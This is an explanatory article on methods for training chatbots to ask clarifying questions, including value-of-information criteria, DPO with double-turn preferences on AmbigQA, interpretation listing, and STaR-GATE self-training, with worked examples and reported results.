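# Training chatbots to ask clarifying questions: methods, graph-based systems and evaluation

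## Why chatbots answer when they should ask

A chatbot asks a clarifying question to find out what a request means or to get information that the request left out. Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that write text one word or part of a word at a time. These models can easily write clarifying questions, but they usually guess what the user meant and answer immediately. Researchers are trying to train them to ask when asking helps, and to choose questions whose answers change the result.

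Suppose a user types "Book me a table in Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The chatbot can pick the likelier city and book, which is a *direct answer*, or it can use a turn (one message by either side) to ask which Cambridge the user means. Guessing saves the user a message if the chatbot is right, but leaves them with a reservation in the wrong city if it isn't.

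### What can be unclear

The Cambridge request is *ambiguous* because it has two or more plausible meanings. An *underspecified* request may have a clear goal but lacks details that the chatbot needs to meet it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. According to *LHAW* (2026), a chatbot that doesn't ask can still give a complete answer to any one reading of an ambiguous request, but it can't solve an underspecified task without the missing information.

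A request can also rest on a *false premise*. "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has one clear meaning and no missing details, but she won only two. The helpful response is to correct the mistake and perhaps ask which prize the user meant. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of financial queries, cites earlier findings that models accept questionable premises and rarely resolve ambiguity unprompted.

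These labels overlap in practice. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguous words and references as underspecification, along with missing components and unclear levels of detail. The Cambridge request is also underspecified, since it doesn't give a time or the number of diners. Whether a request is clear also depends on the user. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) makes this point about personal preferences, and it applies to cities too. A chatbot that knows its user lives in Boston has little need to ask which Cambridge they mean.

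A model that receives such a request has to decide whether to ask a question and what to ask, and it can get either decision wrong independently of the other. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can also detect an ambiguity and still not ask about it, a failure that better detection alone won't fix.

### How a chat model gets its habits

Training starts with next-word prediction. Developers take a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and run it over an enormous body of text. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words), and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token becomes more probable. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the quantity to minimise is

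$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The product of this stage continues text. Given the Cambridge request, it might write the next line of a novel.

Developers then collect requests paired with good replies and apply the same next-word training to the replies, a stage usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to respond like the assistant in these examples. If that assistant seldom asks questions, the model has few to imitate when a request is unclear.

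Next comes preference training. A person, or another model, looks at two replies to the same message and marks the better one, which yields a *preference pair*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model $r$, which gives a reply $y$ to a message $x$ a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a judge prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ is

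$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chat model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits the change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

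Reinforcement learning doesn't need human preferences, though. The reward can come from a program that passes its tests or from a final answer that matches the known one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same situation, scores them all, and compares each score with the group's average. If reply $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is typically

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

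and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. All of this works smoothly when a reply is an answer. A clarifying question is harder to score, because its benefit only appears after the user has replied and the model has used the reply.

### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory supplies a standard for that benefit. A model should ask if the expected value after the user's reply, minus the cost of asking, exceeds the value of the best answer it could give now. Dong and colleagues write the rule out for language-model agents. Let $b$ be the model's beliefs about what the user wants and $V(b)$ the expected value of the best available action under those beliefs. A question $q$ may bring various replies $y$, each of which changes the beliefs to $b_y$. The model should ask when

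$$\sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - c > V(b),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the question to the user in time and effort. The sum minus $V(b)$ is the *value of information* of the question.

Suppose the chatbot estimates a 70% chance that the user means Cambridge, England, and a 30% chance that they mean Cambridge, Massachusetts. A booking in the right city is worth 1 and a booking in the wrong one is worth 0, so guessing England has an expected value of 0.7. If the user's answer to a question would always identify the right city, asking is worth $1 - c$, where $c$ is the penalty for asking. Asking is therefore better than guessing when $c$ is less than 0.3.

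That figure holds only if the model makes good use of the reply. Suppose the longer conversation itself causes errors, so that the model books the right table only 65% of the time after asking. Asking is then worth $0.65 - c$, which is below 0.7 even if $c = 0$. If the chatbot instead botched 35% of all bookings, clarified or not, guessing would be worth only $0.7 \times 0.65 = 0.455$, and asking would still be better for any $c$ below 0.195. Models do sometimes give wrong answers after a good clarification. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) includes this risk in a formal condition for robots that receive spoken or written instructions, by counting the expected loss from the decision that follows the reply as part of the penalty for asking.

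The stakes also matter. If a wrong booking forfeits a deposit and is worth −1, the value of guessing England drops to $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, so asking is better if the question reduces the value by less than 0.6. If the user can easily correct a mistake, guessing first makes more sense, because it needs a correction only 30% of the time, while asking first adds a message every time. If each correction reduces the value by $k$, guessing is worth $1 - 0.3k$, so asking is better only if a correction is more than about 3.3 times as inconvenient as a question. Mistakes are easy to correct in many chatbot requests, such as "Write me a poem about spring", so the chatbot should answer these without asking first.

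Many systems don't compute value at all. They measure uncertainty, usually as *entropy*, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. For Cambridge it is

$$H = -0.7 \log_2 0.7 - 0.3 \log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

A question's *information gain* is the expected fall in entropy from the reply. A perfect answer to "England or Massachusetts?" gains 0.88 bits. The gain is the same whether a mistake costs nothing or costs a deposit. If half of all such dinners are birthdays, "Is it for a birthday?" gains a full bit, more than the question about the city. But asking it is worth nothing if the answer doesn't affect the booking.

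The difference also matters outside toy examples. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two criteria on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on information gain or an entropy threshold came close to the value-based method in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The value-based method also asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct wrong answers, consistent with the calculation above. Dong and colleagues tested a mix of guessing games in which a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. Their value-based agent scored 14.14 after deductions for questions, against 11.49 for the best agent that asked until its confidence passed a fixed threshold, regardless of how much a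 correct answer was worth.

Researchers used the same idea to choose *what* to ask well before today's chatbots. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) ranked clarification questions by the expected value of perfect information, a measure of how useful it would be to learn something before acting. They studied questions on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In their example, someone asks for help with environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system but leaves out the version. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is unhelpful because no answer would help solve the problem. Asking whether the person runs one exact kernel build is also a poor choice because a "no" would rule out very little.

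To score a question $q_i$ about a post $p$, they summed over possible answers $a_j$:

$$\text{EVPI}(q_i \mid p) = \sum_j P(a_j \mid p, q_i)\, U(p + a_j).$$

One neural network estimated how likely each answer was, and another estimated how complete the post would be with that answer added. Both were trained on 61,678 of 77,097 triples of post, question and answer, and the rest were held out for tuning and testing. Candidate questions came from the ten most similar posts. The formula subtracts neither the post's current value nor a penalty for asking, so the method can rank questions about one post but cannot decide whether to ask at all.

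Ten technical experts judged candidate questions for 500 posts, two experts to a post. For 27.7% of posts, the model's top-ranked question was one that at least one expert had picked as best. The figure was 25.2% for a comparable network without the formula and 17.5% for a random order. The gain was modest, and the neural methods no longer differed significantly when Rao and Daumé removed each post's original question from the candidates. The experts agreed little on the single best question (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other. A request often has several good questions, so a test that accepts only one will count other good questions as wrong.

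People roughly follow the value rule, responding to both uncertainty and stakes, though less precisely than the formula. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" Participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when the menu was long and the customer's taste unknown. When the menu was short, they listed everything. In a second experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask for clarification after instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Ratings were about 20 points higher with several cabinets than with one, but a third cabinet had no detectable effect beyond that of a second. Making a mistake more serious added only about 4 points.

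Models without special training often misjudge when to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a study of ambiguous references in dialogue, one such model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It would have scored higher by never asking. Extra reasoning doesn't solve the problem, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked less often as their reasoning effort increased.

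### What preference training does to questions

One explanation for why models answer when they could ask a clarifying question is that preference training rewards answering. Annotators typically compare single replies, and a question seems less complete than an answer.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions. The researchers studied *grounding*, the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the expert, such as the teacher in a lesson, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as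 "I see" in both versions. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain any of these. In the lessons, teachers asked for clarification in 3.77% of their messages and the model in 0.57%. In the other two collections, the model never did.

To look for the cause, they trained an open model, Mistral 7B, with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), testing it at ten points during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning did not detectably change how closely the model's use of grounding acts matched that of humans. DPO made the match worse as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and agreement with humans on clarification. This is consistent with the preference data, in which 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

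The −0.78 measures whether the model clarified at the same moments as the human, not how often it clarified. The overall clarification rate was 0.47% for the fine-tuned Mistral model and 0.93% after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error. Follow-up questions, which are common enough to measure, fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages. In another family of models, DPO cut the rate of grounding acts by 12.1% on average and PPO cut it by 7.0%. The experiments support the claim that preference training of that period made models ask fewer questions and ask them at worse moments, but there is little evidence on how it changed the frequency of clarifying questions in the strict sense.

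Instructions didn't solve the problem either. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, the share of its messages with follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the 27.9% for humans. It still asked clarifying questions at the wrong times.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) later analysed more than 68,000 real conversations from two chatbot logs, WildChat and Bing Chat, and compared them with 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which a human plays the assistant. Chatbots clarified in 2% of their turns, while their users clarified in 6%. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did.

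Human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. Their tasks were narrower, so the comparison is loose, but the chatbots' low rate by itself proves little. The rates of misunderstanding and excess information are more telling. Chatbot users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for people who dealt with a human assistant. And 45% of chatbot turns were "overresponses", which contained more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for human assistants. A chatbot can easily cover every possibility instead of asking, but the user then has more to read.

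Shaikh and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in the WildChat logs. They trained a model to forecast from the first message alone whether the user would correct the chatbot, seek clarification, follow up or do none of these. They kept messages for which the forecast was confident and correct. A tested model scores a point if it asks the appropriate kind of question, or asks nothing where no question is due. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23.23%, below the 33% expected from chance. They got 96.09% right where no question was due but only 2.22% right where one was, because they almost always answered without asking. Using the forecaster to decide when a small Llama model should ask raised its score to 54.48%.

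Some of the RIFTS labels for when a chatbot should ask a question are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, yet a short list of common causes would satisfy many people. The forecaster was only moderately accurate on ordinary messages (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), so it is important that confident cases were selected. The logs can't isolate the effect of preference training, but they do show users fixing misunderstandings that a timely question might have prevented.

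### Small details and missing dimensions

Training a model to ask more often doesn't teach it which questions to ask. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example request "Write a policy brief on hospital readmission". A model might ask whether the user wants APA or MLA citations, which the request leaves open, but the answer barely changes the brief. Asking which patients and what time horizon matter to the readers raises something the user never mentioned, and the answer can change the whole document. Both questions reduce uncertainty, but the second is worth much more under the value rule.

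To train for the more valuable kind, they used writing tasks contributed by 266 professionals from 25 fields. They gave the model the goal and the input facts but hid the recommended procedure and the required form of the output. A second language model that could see the hidden text played the user and answered up to five questions, then GPT-4o wrote the document. A question earned a reward of 1 if its answer drew on at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with PPO.

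Documents based on the trained model's questions met 65% of the items on a checklist, compared with 50% for the same small model before training and 51% when GPT-4o asked the questions. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic conversations lowered the small model's score to 46%. Imitating conversations that contain good questions was evidently not enough here, but rewarding the model for what its questions uncovered did help. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs and preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and those of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 20%.

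The reward doesn't quite match the goal, though. The hidden text includes the required format and style, so a question about citations could earn the same 1 as a question about patients. The reward also doesn't account for the user's time. Some of the trained model's questions are odd to ask a user. For a primary-school maths plan, one was "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", followed by a clause about adapting to pupils' engagement in real time. A teacher might reasonably expect the chatbot to answer that question itself. The annotators had instructions to favour questions that inspire further thought, a criterion that suits this style but is a weaker measure of whether a busy person would want to answer.

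## Judging a question by the answer it leads to: double-turn preferences

Annotators in preference training normally judge a clarifying question before anyone has replied to it, which produces a *single-turn* label. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead assign a *double-turn* label after the user has responded and the model has used the response, so a question's ranking depends on the answer it leads to.

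One argument for double-turn preferences is that single-turn labels teach models to guess. To judge how useful a clarifying question is, an annotator who sees only the question has to imagine the user's response and the model's next message. A direct answer can be judged as it stands, and it looks perfect if it happens to fit what the annotator had in mind, so annotators tend to prefer it. If most of them interpret the request the same way, the model learns to assume that interpretation and fails everyone who meant something else.

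Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, and their experiment doesn't test it, because no person ever chooses between a guess and a question. In the main comparison, all the candidate replies are clarifying questions, and the labels come from either simulated conversations or an existing reward model trained on AI feedback. That comparison can show which labels pick better questions, but not whether human labels taught chatbots to guess. The preference data that Shaikh and colleagues examined is more direct evidence, since the rejected replies contained questions more often than the preferred ones did.

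### Scoring a question across users

The method starts from a request with several acceptable answers, each standing for a user who typed the same words but meant something different. Zhang and colleagues use the example "Who is the highest paid football player?" One user might mean soccer and expect Cristiano Ronaldo, while another might mean American football and expect Joe Burrow. The answer each user expects is their gold answer.

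The model proposes several replies. A direct answer goes to both users unchanged. If the reply is a question, a simulated user (a language model that knows the gold answer) responds to it once for each user. The answering model then reads the request, the question and the response, and gives a final answer. With $k$ users, gold answers $g_i$ and final answers $\hat g_i$, the score of a reply is the share of users who get what they expected:

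$$s = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat g_i = g_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

| Candidate reply | Result for the soccer user | Result for the American football user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cristiano Ronaldo | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| B. Joe Burrow | wrong | right | 0.5 |
| C. Do you mean soccer or American football? | right | right | 1 |
| D. Do you mean a specific time period? | right | wrong | 0.5 |

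Question D fails because both users respond "currently", so the model has to guess and names Ronaldo both times. Question C beats every other reply, but neither user would have picked it under single-turn labels. The soccer user would have picked A and the other user B.

Ties go to the direct answer, so A and B both beat D. If both users had meant soccer, A and C would each score 1 and A would win. A model can therefore learn from the labels when to ask as well as what to ask. But the tie rule gives almost no weight to the user's time. A question that satisfies one more user in a hundred beats a direct answer, even though the other ninety-nine have to take an extra turn. This amounts to setting the cost $c$ in the value rule barely above zero.

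### The DPO loss

Each comparison yields a preference pair, and Zhang and colleagues train on the pairs with DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss. Let $m(y)$ measure how far training has moved the probability of a reply $y$ to the request $x$:

$$m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before DPO. So $m(y)$ is zero if nothing has changed and positive if the reply has become likelier. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is

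$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y_w) - m(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the reward-model formula. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs, and the loss shrinks as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because smaller changes in probability are then enough to bring the loss down.

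Take question C as the preferred reply and the Ronaldo answer as the rejected one. Before training $m$ is zero for both replies, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose training doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, the difference inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. Training pushes hardest on pairs where the model has moved towards the rejected reply. (The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper lacks the leading minus sign. Minimising it as printed would favour the rejected replies.)

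The loss comes from the same objective as RLHF, a high reward with little drift from the starting model. For any reward $r$, the model that best meets this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the request. It cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two replies to the same request. What remains is the expression inside $\sigma$, so DPO can do without a separate reward model.

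The loss treats a clarifying question like any other reply. It trains the model to favor whichever reply is labeled "preferred", so whether the model learns to ask depends on where the labels come from.

### The AmbigQA test

To apply the method at scale, Zhang and colleagues needed requests with several known answers. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had collected plausible answers to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question and wrote a slightly edited version of the question for each answer. For example, "What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy?" has two answers, because the characters marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. More than half of the development and test questions have more than one answer. In a sample of 100, the most common source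 of ambiguity was unclear references to events (39%), followed by unclear properties (27%) and unclear references to people or things (23%).

Many of these ambiguities only become visible after some research, which makes the labels noisy. Two workers who annotated the same question often found different sets of answers, so a third reviewed their work. Some odd cases remained, such as the date of the first Soviet atomic test, for which the answers include both "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m". *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) uses the development set but drops 170 questions because their annotations conflict. The dataset is still a standard test, and *Knowing but Not Showing* also relies on it.

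Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 first wrote example questions for 8,800 requests. For half of the requests it worked from answers that human annotators had found, and for the other half from answers that Llama 2 had produced over repeated attempts. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, each model wrote six candidate questions for each of a further set of Google queries. The labels for these candidates came either from double-turn scoring or from Starling, an off-the-shelf reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn comparisons.

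The test covered 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with GPT-4 as the simulated user. The measure is answer F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of gold answers that it finds. If a model answers the football question with only Ronaldo, its answer is right but it finds only half the gold answers, so its F1 is 67 out of 100. A model that asks a clarifying question must also give each answer to the right user.

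| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, reward-model labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels beat the reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The reward model added little to fine-tuning on Gemma and slightly lowered the score on Llama 3. All the scores are low because these small models had to answer from memory, and asking a clarifying question doesn't help a model that doesn't know the answer.

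The comparison favours double-turn labels in one respect. They reward a question for leading a simulated user to the gold answer, which is almost exactly what the test measures, whereas the Starling reward model was trained to rate general chatbot replies. Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking questions by a softer outcome score, the probability that the model assigns to the gold answers after the simulated responses. This beat the reward model on Llama 3 (35.9) and Gemma (31.5) but not on Llama 2 (27.2). Scoring by outcome therefore helped in most cases, but the results depended on which outcome score was used.

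The source of the example questions also affected the results. With double-turn labels, Llama 2 scored 25.9 when its fine-tuning examples came only from ambiguities that people had found, 28.3 when they came only from Llama 2's own varied answers, and 32.8 with both. The differences were much smaller for Llama 3 and Gemma, whose examples still came from Llama 2's answers. Zhang and colleagues infer that examples should reflect the uncertainty of the model being trained, since a request that is clear to a person may be unclear to the model.

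### Gains where nothing was ambiguous

Compared with reward-model labels, double-turn labels raised F1 more on unambiguous questions (by 7.3 points for Llama 2, 6.7 for Llama 3 and 6.8 for Gemma) than on ambiguous ones (by 2.5, 5.0 and 2.9 points, respectively). This is surprising, because a method that mainly taught models to resolve ambiguity should help more with ambiguous questions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer even when a request is clear. Their examples suggest another explanation, that the simulated user gives hints. One request asks when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out, and the trained Llama 2 model asks whether the user means the one released in 2013 or 2022. The simulated user knows that the gold answer is August 7, 2013, so it picks 2013, and the model then gives the right date. A real user who knew the year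 would have little need to ask. In another example, the request is "Who won the nobel prize for peace in 2014?" and the model simply asks which individual or organisation won it. The simulated user replies with a plural, "The individuals who won", and the model names both laureates when it would otherwise have named one.

The test excludes responses that contain the complete gold answer, but it allows partial hints like these. The examples were all chosen from successes, so they don't show how often this happens. But the simulated user in training also knows the gold answer, so double-turn labels reward any question that draws out a hint. Some of the gain on clear questions, and perhaps on ambiguous ones, probably wouldn't carry over to conversations with people.

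### Deciding whether to ask

A chatbot that always asks clarifying questions would be exhausting to use, so the version that chooses whether to ask matters more in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained this version on pairs that include a direct answer among the candidates. With Llama 2, it asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, much closer to the 21.1 of the model that always answers than to the 32.8 of the one that always asks.

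The model was only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. Asking at random at the same rate gave an F1 of 23.4. The model's decisions matched the human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, against 52.1% for random asking. About 60% of the test questions are ambiguous, so a model that always asked would have scored about 60% on this measure.

The measure doesn't quite match the model's training, which taught it to ask when a question would improve the answer. An ambiguity isn't worth asking about if the model couldn't use the response. A closer measure is whether the model answered directly when the request was clear and its answer would be correct. On this, it scored 61.9%, against 55.4% for random choice. A separate classifier, trained to predict ambiguity, agreed with the human labels more often (59.0%) but led to a slightly lower F1 (23.9). This fits the value rule, under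 which ambiguity alone isn't enough reason to ask.

Poor timing explains only part of the low score. If 56% of requests, chosen at random, went to the Llama 2 model that always asks and the rest went to the one that always answers, the expected F1 would be about 28, well above 24.3. The questions or the direct answers must therefore have got worse when one model had to learn both.

The main results also depend on using two fine-tuned models, one to ask the question and another to give the final answer. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two sets of learned changes into a single model, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 on Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 on Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 on Gemma. The merged Llama 2 model was barely better than the reward-model version with separate models. The method stops after one question, so it can't teach a model to follow up on a vague response.

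### Answering every interpretation at once

Instead of asking which sport the user means, the model could answer for each one: "Cristiano Ronaldo in soccer, Joe Burrow in American football". The user reads a few more words but doesn't need an extra turn. Min and colleagues designed AmbigQA for this kind of reply, and explicitly preferred it to prolonging the conversation with a question.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) introduces IntentRL, which trains a model to reason about what a request could mean and then list up to five interpretations with an answer to each. Training uses a variant of GRPO and needs only the gold answers. If a request has several gold answers, the reward is *recall*, the share of them that the model finds. If it has one, the reward is *precision*, the share of the model's answers that are right, which falls whenever the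 model adds a spurious alternative.

They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two main datasets. Ambrosia contains requests for database queries, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The trained model found every valid query for 74.1% of ambiguous requests. GPT-5.4, a much larger model with instructions to list interpretations but no special training, found them all for 16.0% at its highest reasoning effort. On Abg-CoQA, which contains conversational questions about a passage of text, the trained model found every answer for 61.0% of ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5% before training.

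The trained model still handles clear questions poorly. On Abg-CoQA, only 40.7% of its answers to unambiguous questions matched the gold answer, about the same as before training. Users who ask a clear question would often have to pick the right answer out of a list. Saparina and Lapata argue that offering extra interpretations is safer than guessing what the user meant without saying so. That seems right for risky requests, but for everyday ones the extra interpretations lead to the same overlong replies that Shaikh and colleagues found in chatbot logs.

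They also compared listing with asking. In the asking version, the model used its list of interpretations to write a question, a larger model simulated the user by writing every plausible response, and the first model answered each one. Asking found all the answers for 55.3% of ambiguous questions on Abg-CoQA and 63.4% of ambiguous requests on Ambrosia, compared with 61.0% and 74.1% for listing. Some questions targeted the wrong ambiguity, and the simulated users sometimes missed a valid reading. The comparison also favored listing, because Saparina and Lapata had trained the model only to list and their measure doesn't count the effort of reading a list. The evidence is stronger that good interpretations lead to good questions. When an untrained model asked questions without the list, it found all the answers for only 8.4% of ambiguous requests on Ambrosia.

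AmbigQA is less suited to listing than its design suggests, because about 7% of its questions have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. IntentRL reached an F1 of only 13.6 on the ambiguous questions, mostly because a small model can recall few facts without a source text. This score isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' scores, which come from different models and a different procedure.

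The choice between guessing, listing and asking depends on what each one costs the user. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put those costs into the reward:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot (\text{number of questions}) - \beta \cdot (\text{words in the final answer}),$$

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO.) For the football question, a guess is right half the time, so resolving the ambiguity is worth 50 points. Suppose that naming the second player adds ten words. If a question costs 2 points and each word costs 0.1, listing costs 1 extra point and is the best choice. At 0.7 points per word, as might suit a voice assistant, listing costs 7 and asking is better.

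Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, to adjust its behavior to two penalties stated in its instructions, one for asking questions and one for using words. They generated many conversations with a simulated user for each combination of penalties and averaged the rewards across interpretations, so that a lucky guess wouldn't count as a good strategy. Then they fine-tuned the model on the best conversations. On AmbigQA questions with doubtful labels filtered out, the trained model asked in 54.8% of conversations when there was no penalty for questions and 18.3% when the penalty was 20 points. It also listed answers less often as the penalty for words rose. Instructions alone were unreliable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model without this training, asked *more* often as the penalty for a question rose, from 23.6% to 49.6%.

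When a question has two or three readings and the answers are short and factual, a list of answers is usually better than a clarifying question. For example, a chatbot can name the highest-paid player in each of two sports. A list also helps users who couldn't answer a clarifying question. Someone who asks which state ruled Silesia after Bohemia may not know enough history to say which century they mean, but can still learn from a list of rulers. A clarifying question is better if there are many readings, if each answer is long, or if the model has to act, such as by booking a table in one of two cities called Cambridge. Saparina and Lapata suggest a mixture in which the chatbot offers its interpretations as a menu and the user can still type something else, but they haven't tested which format users prefer.

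## Training on simulated conversations: STaR-GATE, ACT and CLAIM

Double-turn labels require someone to collect requests with several known answers. STaR-GATE, ACT and CLAIM avoid this by generating much of their own training data. They use *self-training*, in which a model learns partly from text it wrote, after a test filters out the bad attempts. Each system uses a different test. STaR-GATE keeps questions whose replies make an ideal, personalised answer more probable. ACT favours asking a question at points where a person asked one, provided the conversation then reaches the right answer. CLAIM picks the question whose reply brings several models closest to agreement.

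### STaR-GATE: making the ideal answer more probable

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives three language models different roles. The *questioner*, Mistral 7B, is the model being trained. It receives an everyday request and asks clarifying questions. The *role-player*, the larger Mixtral, answers them as an invented character whose description the questioner doesn't receive. The *oracle*, GPT-4, receives the description and the request but not the conversation, and writes the ideal answer for that character.

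One character is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. She sails to relax and exchanges mysterious letters with a stranger. She asks, "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?" The oracle tells her to brush up on her research and check her internet connection, because an interview from such a remote place will probably be online.

For each pair of request and character, the questioner and role-player hold ten conversations with one to three questions each. The score of a conversation $s$ about a request $x$ is

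$$\log p_0(g \mid x, s),$$

where $g$ is the oracle's answer and $p_0$ is the probability that the original Mistral model gives it after reading the conversation. Andukuri and colleagues keep the best of the ten conversations. With 250 requests and 50 characters, each round yields 12,500 of them.

STaR-GATE then fine-tunes the original model on the questions in these conversations, but not on the role-player's replies, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the user. The new model holds the conversations for the next round, which uses a different set of requests and characters. The scoring model never changes, so the questioner has to raise its score by getting more informative replies, not by learning to write like the oracle.

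A model that trains only on questions loses the ability to answer. Andukuri and colleagues therefore have the previous round's model answer the request at the end of each winning conversation, and they add this answer to the training example. Without these answers, the model responded to Zara's explanation with another question, and its results got worse with each round. Training on the oracle's answers also failed, because these contain facts that the conversation never revealed. The model learned to invent such facts and advised Zara to practise with "your pet python, Nimbus", although she has no python.

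The full method was tested by having GPT-4, which could see the character's description, compare the trained model's final answers with the original model's. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer in 72% of about 300 comparisons. The original model had also asked questions before answering, so this figure doesn't measure the benefit of asking over guessing.

Better questions explain only part of the gain. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations, its win rate was 57% after two rounds and 50% after three. Most of the improvement appeared only when the trained model also wrote the answers, so learning to use replies seems to have mattered at least as much as learning to ask questions.

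The oracle may not need to be a stronger model. In an exploratory test with Llama 3 8B in all three roles, the win rate after one round was 65%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the oracle.

### Users who are too easy to read

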